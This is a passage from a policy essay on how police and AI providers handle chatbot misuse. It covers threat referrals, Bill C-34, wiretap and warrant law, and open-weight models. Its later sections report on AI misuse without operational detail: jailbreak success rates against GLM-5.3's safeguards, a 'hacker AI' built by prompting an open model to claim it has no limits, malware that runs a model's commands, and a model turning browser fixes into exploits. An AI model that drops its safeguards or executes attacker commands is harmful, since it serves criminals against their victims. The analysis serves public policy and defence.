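OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to news reports of two cases. One involved cyberstalking in Florida. In the other, the FBI passed information from OpenAI to Brazil's justice ministry about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over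 only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

The dates imply that the police detained the man around 20 June, so this referral came before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on. The case is unresolved. It may still be a success if the man was serious, but the lawyer's complaint is reasonable. A violent sentence could be a plan, or an answer to a question the model asked as part of a story, and the police need both sides of the conversation to tell which.

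OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months, beginning in early 2027, but has not committed to including the outcomes of its referrals. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will also give users under 18 less practical information about weapons. Rijo adds that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who remains fixated on hurting another person.

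### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government has proposed a broader online safety law, Bill C-34. Most of the public debate is about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but the bill also covers large chatbot services. Its first-reading text does not require providers to report dangerous users to the police.

Instead, a new Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a provider *should* notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously hurt another person. This standard is lower than OpenAI's because the danger need not be imminent.

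Each provider would also have to publish a safety plan describing its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police. The plan would normally state how many notifications the provider had made and to which agencies. The provider would tell the commission the circumstances of each notification, but could not publish them. These rules would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's October announcement, but not the most important one, because providers would not have to report what the police found.

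Under Bill C-34, if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to stop and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. The bill requires only that the service direct the user, but Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* describes this as a duty to refer the conversation itself, possibly to the police. The article's broader concern about self-censorship is more reasonable, since people may not distinguish between being directed to a crisis service and having their conversation referred, and a provider that has to publish its criteria may feel pressure to report more.

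The bill does not require providers to search conversations for harmful content. It also exempts private messages on social media, so its duties would apply when someone plans an attack with a chatbot but not when two people plan one in private messages. In that respect, Canada would treat private messages, but not chatbot conversations, much as American law treats telephone calls.

The bill would let anyone who uses a chatbot report its harmful answers to the company. This would help a user whom the chatbot has encouraged to hurt themselves, but not the intended victim of a user's crime, who never sees the answers.

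MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that on 5 December the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee. One day of public testimony remained, and the committee planned to consider amendments in the new year. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect. Even if the bill passes quickly, the police guidelines could take a long time. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) quotes an opposition member who said the government expected to need 12 to 18 months or more to get the regulator working.

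### Child abuse images, where reporting is compulsory

American law already requires online companies to report one kind of crime. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit, runs the CyberTipline and forwards reports to the police. A large company that deliberately fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. But the law does not require companies to search for the material, partly because courts might then treat those searches as the government's own, as *Clegg* suggests.

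| Rule | What has to be present | Is a report compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency exception | Good-faith belief in an emergency with a danger of death or serious injury | No |
| OpenAI's policy | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Only under the company's own rules |
| Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person | No, but guidelines would say when to report |
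| US law on child abuse material | Knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | Yes |

Compulsory reporting produces far more reports. OpenAI sent 126,597 to the CyberTipline between January and June 2026, compared with about 75,000 in the same months of 2025 and 947 in 2024. The 2026 figure works out to about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times OpenAI's rate of referrals for violence. More users, more ways to upload images and better detection probably all contributed to the growth.

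The material itself is illegal, and software can often identify it by comparing an image's digital fingerprint with those of images already known to investigators. A reviewer does not have to predict what the user will do next. There is no such list of known examples for threats of violence, and most violent writing is legal.

Even so, companies sometimes report innocent users. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

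A large number of reports can also hide the urgent ones. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that the police could not easily tell which CyberTipline reports would lead to a child in danger, often because companies had left out basic information. AI companies have added to this problem. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had filed most of the previous year's more than one million AI-related reports, after searching data meant for training its models. The center could do little with Amazon's reports because the company had not said where the material came from.

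### The cost of reporting earlier

A lower threshold will catch some dangerous people whom a higher one misses, but each further reduction tends to add more innocent people for every dangerous one. Suppose reviewers flag 1,000 users as worrying, and ten of them would go on to attack somebody. A company with a high threshold might refer 50 users to the police, including four of the ten, while one with a lower threshold might refer 500, including eight. With the lower threshold, the police would hear about four more potential attackers and 446 more people who would not have attacked anyone.

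Whether that is a good exchange depends largely on what the police do next. A phone call or a visit from an officer with a mental health nurse might be acceptable, but an armed raid would not be. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch, an unarmed man, after a stranger made a hoax phone call about a murder at his address. Someone could cause a similar raid by typing threats into another person's ChatGPT account, so investigators should check who was using the account before sending anyone to the door.

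A police officer who received a complaint about a telephone call could check it by interviewing the victim, asking for the log of calls and finding out whether the caller was a stranger or an angry relative. When an AI provider refers a user to the police, there may be no victim yet, and the officer has only the user's words and the provider's opinion of them.

Reporting can also discourage the people it is supposed to help from speaking openly. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before they tell a doctor, but not if they expect the police to arrive. Therapists' patients may react in a similar way. In a 2014 paper, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they introduced a duty for therapists to warn, like the one in *Tarasoff*. Edwards estimated that a mandatory duty increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients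 kept their intentions to themselves or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and other things that affect murder rates can change at the same time as state laws, but it is a good reason not to assume that more warnings would reduce deaths.

Instead of calling the police, a provider can end the conversation, connect the user to a crisis line or, if the user has agreed in advance, contact a friend. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact in case they needed support. These responses suit a user who is distressed and has no plan. When someone describes a weapon they have and a place they intend to attack, the provider should call the police, because delay is much more dangerous than a mistaken police visit.

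### Finding out whether referrals prevent harm

A count of referrals measures how often a company called the police, not what would have happened if it hadn't. To learn more, an outsider would need to follow each case from the flag onwards, including how many accounts the software flagged, how many of those accounts were reviewed by staff, how long the review took, and whether the police visited, found a weapon, brought charges or concluded that the person was harmless.

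The missed cases are just as important. After every serious attack, investigators could ask the main providers whether the attacker had an account, whether software had flagged it and why nobody had referred it to the police. Tumbler Ridge was a missed case that came to light because OpenAI checked its records after the attacker's name became public. A systematic check would show whether that case was unusual.

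The fairest test would compare users whom reviewers narrowly decided to refer to the police with users they narrowly decided not to refer. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, so a difference in later violence would be good evidence of the referral's effect. Independent researchers could match the users' names to police records without publishing the names.

Such a study would need several years of data, because serious attacks are rare. Suppose that OpenAI makes 800 referrals a year and that, without a referral, one in 100 of those users would commit a serious attack, or about eight a year. If there were only four attacks in a year, referrals might have prevented the other four, but chance alone would produce four or fewer about one year in ten. Researchers could learn sooner from more common outcomes, such as whether officers found a weapon or a written plan.

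Bill C-34 could make some of this information available. It would let the commission order a provider to give approved researchers access to much of the data behind its safety plan, but not to the conversations. The police records would have to come from somewhere else.

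## Government access to calls and to AI conversations

The police often suspect someone without having received a complaint or referral, and want that person's communications from the company that handles them. American law made call records fairly easy to get and telephone conversations difficult, and Congress later required telephone companies to build networks that the police could tap. AI providers already store conversations in readable form, so the police can get them without such a requirement, and in some ways more easily than they can tap a telephone.

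### When the Constitution began to protect calls

In 1928 the Supreme Court held in *Olmstead v. United States* that tapping a telephone line outside a house was not a search, because the agents had not entered the house. The Fourth Amendment therefore did not restrict such wiretaps until two decisions in 1967 changed the rule.

*Berger v. New York* concerned a state law that let judges authorise eavesdropping for two months at a time. Investigators had used it to plant recorders in two offices, and the recordings helped convict Ralph Berger of conspiring to bribe the chairman of the state liquor authority. The Court struck down the law because it did not require the police to name a particular crime, describe the conversations they wanted, stop once they had those conversations, or afterwards tell the person they had recorded.

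In *Katz v. United States*, FBI agents attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles that Charles Katz used to phone bets to Miami and Boston. They recorded about 18 minutes of the calls, and only Katz's side. The Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth. It accepted that they had been careful but said a judge should have set the limits beforehand. Later courts adopted the test in Justice Harlan's separate opinion, which asks whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

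### What a wiretap order requires

The 1968 wiretap statute met most of the objections in *Berger* and also restricts monitoring by telephone companies. An order to listen to someone's calls normally involves six steps.

1. A senior prosecutor approves the application. The suspected crime must be on a list in the statute.
2. An investigator swears to the facts, identifies the telephone and explains why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous.
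3. A judge decides whether there is probable cause, meaning good factual grounds, to believe that the suspect is committing the crime and that the tap will pick up conversations about it.
4. The police may listen for up to 30 days. They need a new application to continue.
5. The officers must limit how much they hear of unrelated conversations. They typically listen for a minute or two, switch off and check again later.
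6. Afterwards the judge seals the recordings, and the people named in the order normally receive notice within 90 days.

In an emergency the police can start listening first, but they must apply for an order within 48 hours.

This procedure is expensive, and the police use it sparingly. Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, 24% fewer than the year before, according to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). The average cost was $92,963, mostly because people have to listen. The investigations led to 5,633 arrests, or about three per order. Courts convicted 503 people in wiretap cases that year, but many of them had probably been arrested in earlier years, so dividing the two figures would not give a conviction rate. The wiretap count excludes foreign intelligence wiretaps and recordings made with one speaker's consent.

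About half of the applications concerned drugs. Drug gangs have to coordinate by telephone, so tapping one suspect's line can lead the police to many others. Wiretaps were never a practical way to find an unknown swindler among millions of subscribers, and the law also ruled this out by requiring applicants to identify a telephone and explain their suspicion.

### The lower bar for call records

In 1976 a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then made threatening calls to her home. The police identified a suspect, Michael Smith, from his car. At their request, and without a warrant, the telephone company attached to his line a pen register, which records the numbers dialled but not the conversation, and it showed a call to McDonough.

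The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that recording the numbers dialed from a telephone was not a search. The Court reasoned that customers voluntarily give the numbers to the phone company and know that it can record them (Bazan, Stevens and Yeh, *Government Access to Phone Calling Activity and Related Records*, 2006). It noted that companies routinely used pen registers, which record dialed numbers, to check bills and catch fraud. The ruling became part of the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business. Justice Marshall objected that people had no realistic alternative to using the telephone.

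Congress added some protection for the numbers people dial in 1986, but much less than for their conversations. To record numbers as someone dials them, a prosecutor has to certify that the information is relevant to an investigation, and the judge then has to issue the order. For records of past calls, a subpoena is usually enough.

The low bar also permitted searches on a very large scale. In 2013 the New York Times revealed Hemisphere, a programme under which the government paid AT&T to place its employees alongside drug investigators. The employees could search records of calls that had passed through AT&T's switches since 1987, including calls by other companies' customers. The database grew by about four billion records a day. Agencies used administrative subpoenas, which they can issue without a judge. The programme could find a suspect's replacement phone from the pattern of calls,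 much as AT&T's fraud staff recognised customers who returned under new names.

Training slides described successful cases and included instructions for agents to keep the programme out of official documents. That secrecy made it hard for defendants to challenge the evidence and for outsiders to find out how often the searches led to the wrong person. In 2023 Senator Ron Wyden disclosed that the programme was still running under a different name.

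### Making telephone networks ready for wiretaps

On the old network, a technician could tap a call by connecting equipment to the suspect's pair of wires. By the early 1990s, digital exchanges, mobile phones and call forwarding meant there was often no single pair of wires to tap. The FBI told Congress that its agents had court orders that carriers could not comply with, and asked for a law requiring carriers to design their networks for interception.

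The U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), known as CALEA, did this. It requires what engineers call lawful intercept. When a carrier receives a court order or other lawful authorisation, it must be able to do four things:

- separate one customer's communications from everyone else's and let the government intercept them as they happen
- provide the data about each call, such as the numbers, quickly enough to match it to the conversation
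- deliver both to a place outside the carrier's premises
- do so without alerting the customer or exposing other people's calls.

Under CALEA, the police cannot activate a wiretap inside a carrier's exchange themselves; one of the carrier's employees has to do it. The law also does not let the police dictate a network's design or stop a carrier from introducing a new service.

The government could pay carriers to modify equipment they had installed by the beginning of 1995, and Congress authorised $500 million for this. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves. They could ask the FCC for relief if compliance was not "reasonably achievable". In deciding, the FCC took account of public safety, privacy and the cost of basic telephone service.

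Under CALEA, a carrier must decrypt a call only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. If two customers use an app whose keys exist only on their own phones, the carrier can deliver only the scrambled data. Encryption has become a serious limit on wiretaps. In 2025 investigators reported encryption in 525 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them, or 93%.

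CALEA originally left out "information services", which included email and most of the internet. But it let the FCC add services that had replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. In 2005 the FCC used that power to cover broadband companies and internet calling services that connect to ordinary telephone numbers. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006, and the companies had to comply by May 2007.

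### What happened when intruders reached the wiretap systems

Opponents of CALEA had warned that criminals and foreign spies could use the same access. In 2005 Vodafone's Greek subsidiary discovered that intruders had secretly activated the interception software in its exchanges to tap about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the management system that would have shown its staff which taps were running.

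A much larger intrusion came to light in the United States in October 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had entered the networks of Verizon, AT&T and other carriers and may have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency confirmed the next month that the hackers had copied some information covered by law enforcement requests. This can reveal whom American investigators suspect, possibly including Chinese spies. The hackers also stole many call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

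CALEA was only one cause. Investigators found that the hackers had exploited old, unpatched network equipment. The hackers could have stolen call records even from carriers that had no wiretap systems, but without those systems they would have had no ready-made way to intercept calls and no central list of police targets to copy.

In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, and proposed that they certify each year that they had a security plan. A new majority revoked the ruling that November by two votes to one, calling it unlawful and ineffective. It relied instead on voluntary promises from the carriers. The carriers still had to maintain the wiretap systems, but the FCC had withdrawn its clearest general rule for protecting them.

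### Why AI needs no mandate

A telephone conversation normally leaves no recording, so a wiretap can capture only what people say after it starts. With a warrant, the government can obtain months or years of past conversations from an AI provider, which does not need special equipment to find them.

Governments are asking for this information more often, though still not very often.

| Provider and period | Requests for account data | Requests for conversations or files |
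|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 |

Government requests to OpenAI for users' conversations grew elevenfold in 18 months. OpenAI received 75 in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62, involving 84 accounts. Anthropic complied with both of the requests it received for conversations, but with only seven of the 20 for account data. Neither company's entry in the table includes national security demands, which American law lets companies report only in wide ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 of these for the second half of 2025.

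Google's published figures combine demands for Gemini data with those for Gmail, search and its other services. Microsoft received about 27,400 requests concerning consumer accounts in the second half of 2025, roughly 90 times OpenAI's total. OpenAI's total may be low because police do not yet think of asking AI companies, or because they already have the conversations from a suspect's phone. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave officers his passcode, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

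### The first warrants

The first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data was unusual because investigators did not know whose account they wanted. In 2025 a suspect in a child exploitation case told an undercover agent online that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek, and he shared the answer. Prosecutors obtained a warrant that identified the account by that prompt and answer and ordered OpenAI to provide the user's name, internet addresses and other details.

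In other cases the police already had a suspect. The FBI used a warrant to get one person's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In June 2026 a securities fraud defendant named Kim tried to block a warrant for his ChatGPT records, arguing that it was too broad and would expose his communications with his lawyer. The judge first told OpenAI not to respond (Inner City Press, 2026) but then refused to quash the warrant. Kim can still claim that particular conversations are privileged, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026).

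That claim may be difficult to win. In February 2026, a judge in Manhattan held in *United States v. Heppner* that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner had not used it at his lawyer's direction. Woods Rogers' *Your AI Chatbot Just Became a Federal Witness* explains that the judge also found the conversations were not confidential, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to share them with the authorities.

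These warrants are easier to get than a wiretap order. An ordinary search warrant requires probable cause and a description of what the police want. Police don't have to try other methods first, get a senior prosecutor's approval or be investigating a crime on a special list. Congress imposed those extra conditions on wiretaps because they collect a large amount of private conversation, much of it irrelevant. A warrant for a year of someone's ChatGPT history can do the same, so judges would be wise to limit it to particular dates and subjects.

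### How long the conversations last

Investigators with a warrant can obtain only what the provider still has. Under policies in force in late 2025, OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. Google deleted Gemini conversations after 18 months unless the user chose a different period, but copies that human reviewers had seen stayed on file for up to three years. Anthropic kept consumer conversations for up to five years if the user allowed it to train models on them, and kept those that broke its rules for up to two years. Many business customers negotiate shorter periods, and some negotiate no storage at all.

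Under the Stored Communications Act, the police can ask a company to preserve a particular account's existing data for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, and they can renew the request once. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

OpenAI had to preserve much more for a civil lawsuit. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to keep all ChatGPT outputs, including those that users had deleted, for the newspapers and authors suing it over copyright. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright. That autumn the court ended the general duty to keep new conversations, but OpenAI had to retain what it had already saved. Stein later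 ordered it to produce 20 million logs with identifying details removed, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026).

For several months, hundreds of millions of people could not remove their conversations from OpenAI's computers by deleting them, because of a dispute they had no part in. Police with a warrant for one of those users could have asked for the preserved copies too.

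### Does the Fourth Amendment protect a chat?

The government could argue that *Smith* settles the matter. A ChatGPT user voluntarily sends words to OpenAI, which stores them and may screen them for misuse. OpenAI is also a party to the exchange, whereas the telephone company in *Katz* only carried a call between two customers. People who confide in someone generally take the risk that the other person will tell the police.

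Two more recent decisions weaken that argument. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that getting even seven days of them was a search. The records revealed far more about a person's life than a list of dialled numbers, and people could hardly avoid creating them, because they need a phone to take part in modern life. Marshall had made a similar point about the telephone in 1979.

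In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining even two hours of location data was a search. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant, which required Google to look for phones within 150 metres of the bank. The Court compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when stored on Google's servers, and said that users do not give up their privacy merely by using the ordinary services on their phones.

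A conversation with a chatbot is more like an email or a diary than a list of telephone numbers. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant for emails stored by a provider, even though the provider could read them in some circumstances. Suarez and Mieczkowski think *Warshak* and *Chatrie* together make a strong case for protecting chats. They add that neither the Supreme Court nor the federal appeals court covering Florida, where Suarez practises, has decided the question.

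*Heppner* shows how a judge might rule the other way, though it concerned legal privilege, not the Fourth Amendment. A provider's privacy policy can defeat a claim of privilege because privilege depends on strict confidentiality. But it would be odd for the same policy to remove constitutional protection, since tenants keep their rights against police searches even though a landlord may enter to make repairs. Provider screening creates a similar risk. In *Smith*, the Court cited the telephone company's fraud checks as a reason customers could not expect privacy, and the government could make the same argument about classifiers that screen AI conversations.

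For now, much of the protection comes from statute and company policy. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant for prompts and answers. Courts have long treated messages between a person and a website as electronic communications, and the government cited the Act when it applied for the Sherlock Holmes warrant, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the language from an old form. The argument became less certain in December, when the Tumbler Ridge judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for conversations, but xAI's also mentions subpoenas and other court orders. If the courts found that neither the Act nor the Fourth Amendment protected chats, a company's policy could not stop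 the police from enforcing a valid subpoena.

### Asking for everyone who typed the same thing

A telephone company could tell the police who had called a particular number, but not who had discussed a particular subject. An AI provider may be able to search its stored conversations by subject. A reverse warrant uses this kind of search to find suspects by demanding the identity of everyone whose data matches a description.

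The number of innocent people this exposes depends on how rare the description is. The question about Sherlock Holmes and Q, with a date and the text of the answer, probably matched only one account. But suppose police investigating a poisoning asked for the name of everyone who had mentioned the poison in the previous month. If 500 million people used the service and one in 100,000 had mentioned it, the provider would have to hand over 5,000 names, mostly of innocent people such as students, worried parents and readers of detective novels.

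Courts disagree about these warrants. Colorado's highest court allowed evidence from a Google keyword warrant in 2023 because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that geofence warrants were unconstitutional general searches. *Chatrie* left the lower court to decide whether the geofence warrant itself was valid. Companies can also resist them. Google refused a 2023 demand for information about hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone left pipe bombs there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). Google had complied with earlier warrants in the same investigation.

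Reverse warrants can also become routine quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location data onto users' own devices and could no longer answer such warrants. An AI provider could do something similar with old conversations, but it would lose the stored text that helps it recognise returning scammers and link their accounts.

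### What an intercept mandate would add

CALEA's exemption for information services includes businesses that offer a way of "generating" or "processing" information over a network, which describes a chatbot well. The FCC extended the law to internet calling, but it probably could not do the same for AI, because chatbots have not replaced local telephone service. Congress would have to write a new mandate.

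Live access could sometimes be useful. If hackers were using a stolen key to attack companies, police watching the requests as they arrived could warn the next victim, whereas a warrant for stored data might come after the attack. A mandate for live access could also help with providers that keep no conversations. But judges can already order a provider to give the technical help needed for a wiretap, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can usually copy one account's traffic without redesigning anything. A mandate would mainly help with unprepared small providers and with services designed so that even their operators cannot read what users type. If it had CALEA's encryption exception, it might not cover those services.

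The police would also learn less about a criminal group from tapping AI accounts than from tapping telephones. A drug dealer's calls identify suppliers and customers, but a chatbot conversation involves only one person. The best targets would be gangs that use a model for much of their daily work, like the Cambodian scammers who used one to translate messages between supervisors and staff.

The police would still need to know which account to tap. Canadian police could not have tapped Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, because OpenAI had not told them about it. Even if OpenAI had told them, a tap on that account alone would have missed the second account. Ordering a provider to search everyone's conversations for suspects would avoid this problem but come very close to the open-ended eavesdropping the Court rejected in *Berger*.

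Detectives usually start work after a crime, so a law that made providers store every conversation for a fixed period might be more useful to them than live interception. It would also create a larger target for groups like Salt Typhoon, containing people's medical worries and business secrets as well as call records. The existing power to preserve one suspect's data for 90 days carries much less risk and is enough in most cases where the police act before the provider deletes the conversation.

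## Models that run without a provider

Nearly every method of policing telephone misuse relied on a phone company, which could record a call, trace it or disconnect the caller. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer deals with no such company, so no company holds a chat history that police could obtain with a warrant.

### Carterfone and the customer's own equipment

American telephone customers won the right to use equipment that the telephone company had not supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a cradle called the Carterfone that connected a telephone handset to a two-way radio, so that someone on a ranch or an oil field could talk to a caller on the telephone network. AT&T warned customers that the device violated its tariff, which banned outside attachments. In 1968 the FCC ruled that the ban was unreasonable and that customers could attach equipment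 that did not harm the network. The ruling opened the way for other companies' answering machines, fax machines and modems.

Carterfone is a good precedent for letting people control the tools they use. But Carter's customers still called over the telephone company's lines, so the company could keep a record of each call, trace a threatening one to its source, and disconnect a bookmaker regardless of the equipment he used. The ruling gave customers control of the telephone but not the network, whereas someone who downloads a model controls the equivalent of both.

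### What remains of the four jobs

The developer of a downloaded model never sees the prompts, so it cannot screen them, look for odd patterns of use or refer anyone to the police. Other people may still notice the results. A pensioner can report a scam, and a company can find an intruder on its computers, but by then the offender has usually finished using the model.

In 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a hacker in Zhuhai, China, whose AI agent had accidentally put his files on the open internet, including his target lists and access keys. He was using DeepSeek's models through DeepSeek's hosted service, so the company could have examined his requests. OpenAI had disabled an account it linked to the hacking campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. If he had run everything on his own machine, the agent's mistake would have been the only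 one of these opportunities to detect him.

To identify a suspect, the police have to follow traces outside the model, such as the bank account that received the money or the server that sent the emails. Detectives did this long before AI. If they find the computer that ran the model, they may also find the conversations. Many programs for running models save them by default, though a careful user can turn that off.

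The developer also can't stop the misuse. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security holes than the company had planned. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. Until then, Z.ai could still have decided to keep them private. The police can seize a criminal's computer, but they can't stop an accomplice from downloading the same weights.

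Punishment is the one part of policing that hardly changes when a model runs without a provider. Fraud carries the same sentence whichever model was used to commit it. But a sentence deters people only if they think they might be caught, and they are less likely to be caught when there is no provider.

### Misuse of open-weight models so far

People can remove the safeguards that developers train into these models, but often they don't need to. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and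 colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software.

State-linked groups already use open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware designed to collect files from government computers. It sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to hackers working for Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so that company could still have cut off its access.

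The Chinese influence campaign against Japan's prime minister relied less on AI providers' servers. According to HEAL Security, the wider operation ran DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 locally to monitor and profile people and to write material, and used ChatGPT to polish its documents. This helps explain why ChatGPT's refusal to plan the campaign did not stop it. OpenAI learned of the operation only because one of the operation's members also used ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosts.

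Ordinary criminals have achieved less. Sellers on underground websites charge between $60 and $700 for access to a supposedly unrestricted "hacker AI". After the source code of one such service leaked, researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University found that it used an open model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pretend that it had no limits. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the advertised virus generator did not exist and that the service mostly paraphrased public articles. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security analyst said that attackers could now download GLM-5.2 and build such tools themselves, though another expert said that many AI-made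 attacks seen so far were poor.

These cases were discovered through a leak, captured malware and a user who was also talking to ChatGPT. Someone who keeps a model on a private machine and avoids such mistakes will not appear in any threat report, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how common this misuse is.

### How far behind are the open models?

The best hosted models are still ahead of anything people can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, the downloadable model GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

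In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best hosted models on hacking. For abilities in general, Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag may be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* found a much larger gap on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, than on published ones.

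| Estimate | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | General | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | General | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

When hosted models are improving quickly, an open model that is only a few months behind can be much less capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release openly. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated company attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3 did complete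 the whole company attack in one of ten attempts, although the simulated network had no defenders watching it.

Defenders can use the delay to prepare. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building attacks, was available to everyone by the end of August, so defenders had less than five months to prepare.

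Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases of the browser, the model turned such fixes into attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. A software company could reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

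The delay helps much less against fraud. A scammer needs a model that writes a convincing letter in the victim's language, and downloadable models have been able to do that for some time.

### EncroChat: police inside an encrypted network

Encrypted calling is the closest telephone equivalent to a model without a provider, because the carrier has nothing readable to give the police. But the carrier still has a subscriber for each line, and the company that provides the encryption usually has servers, accounts and a way to update its software. European police broke into EncroChat through its servers.

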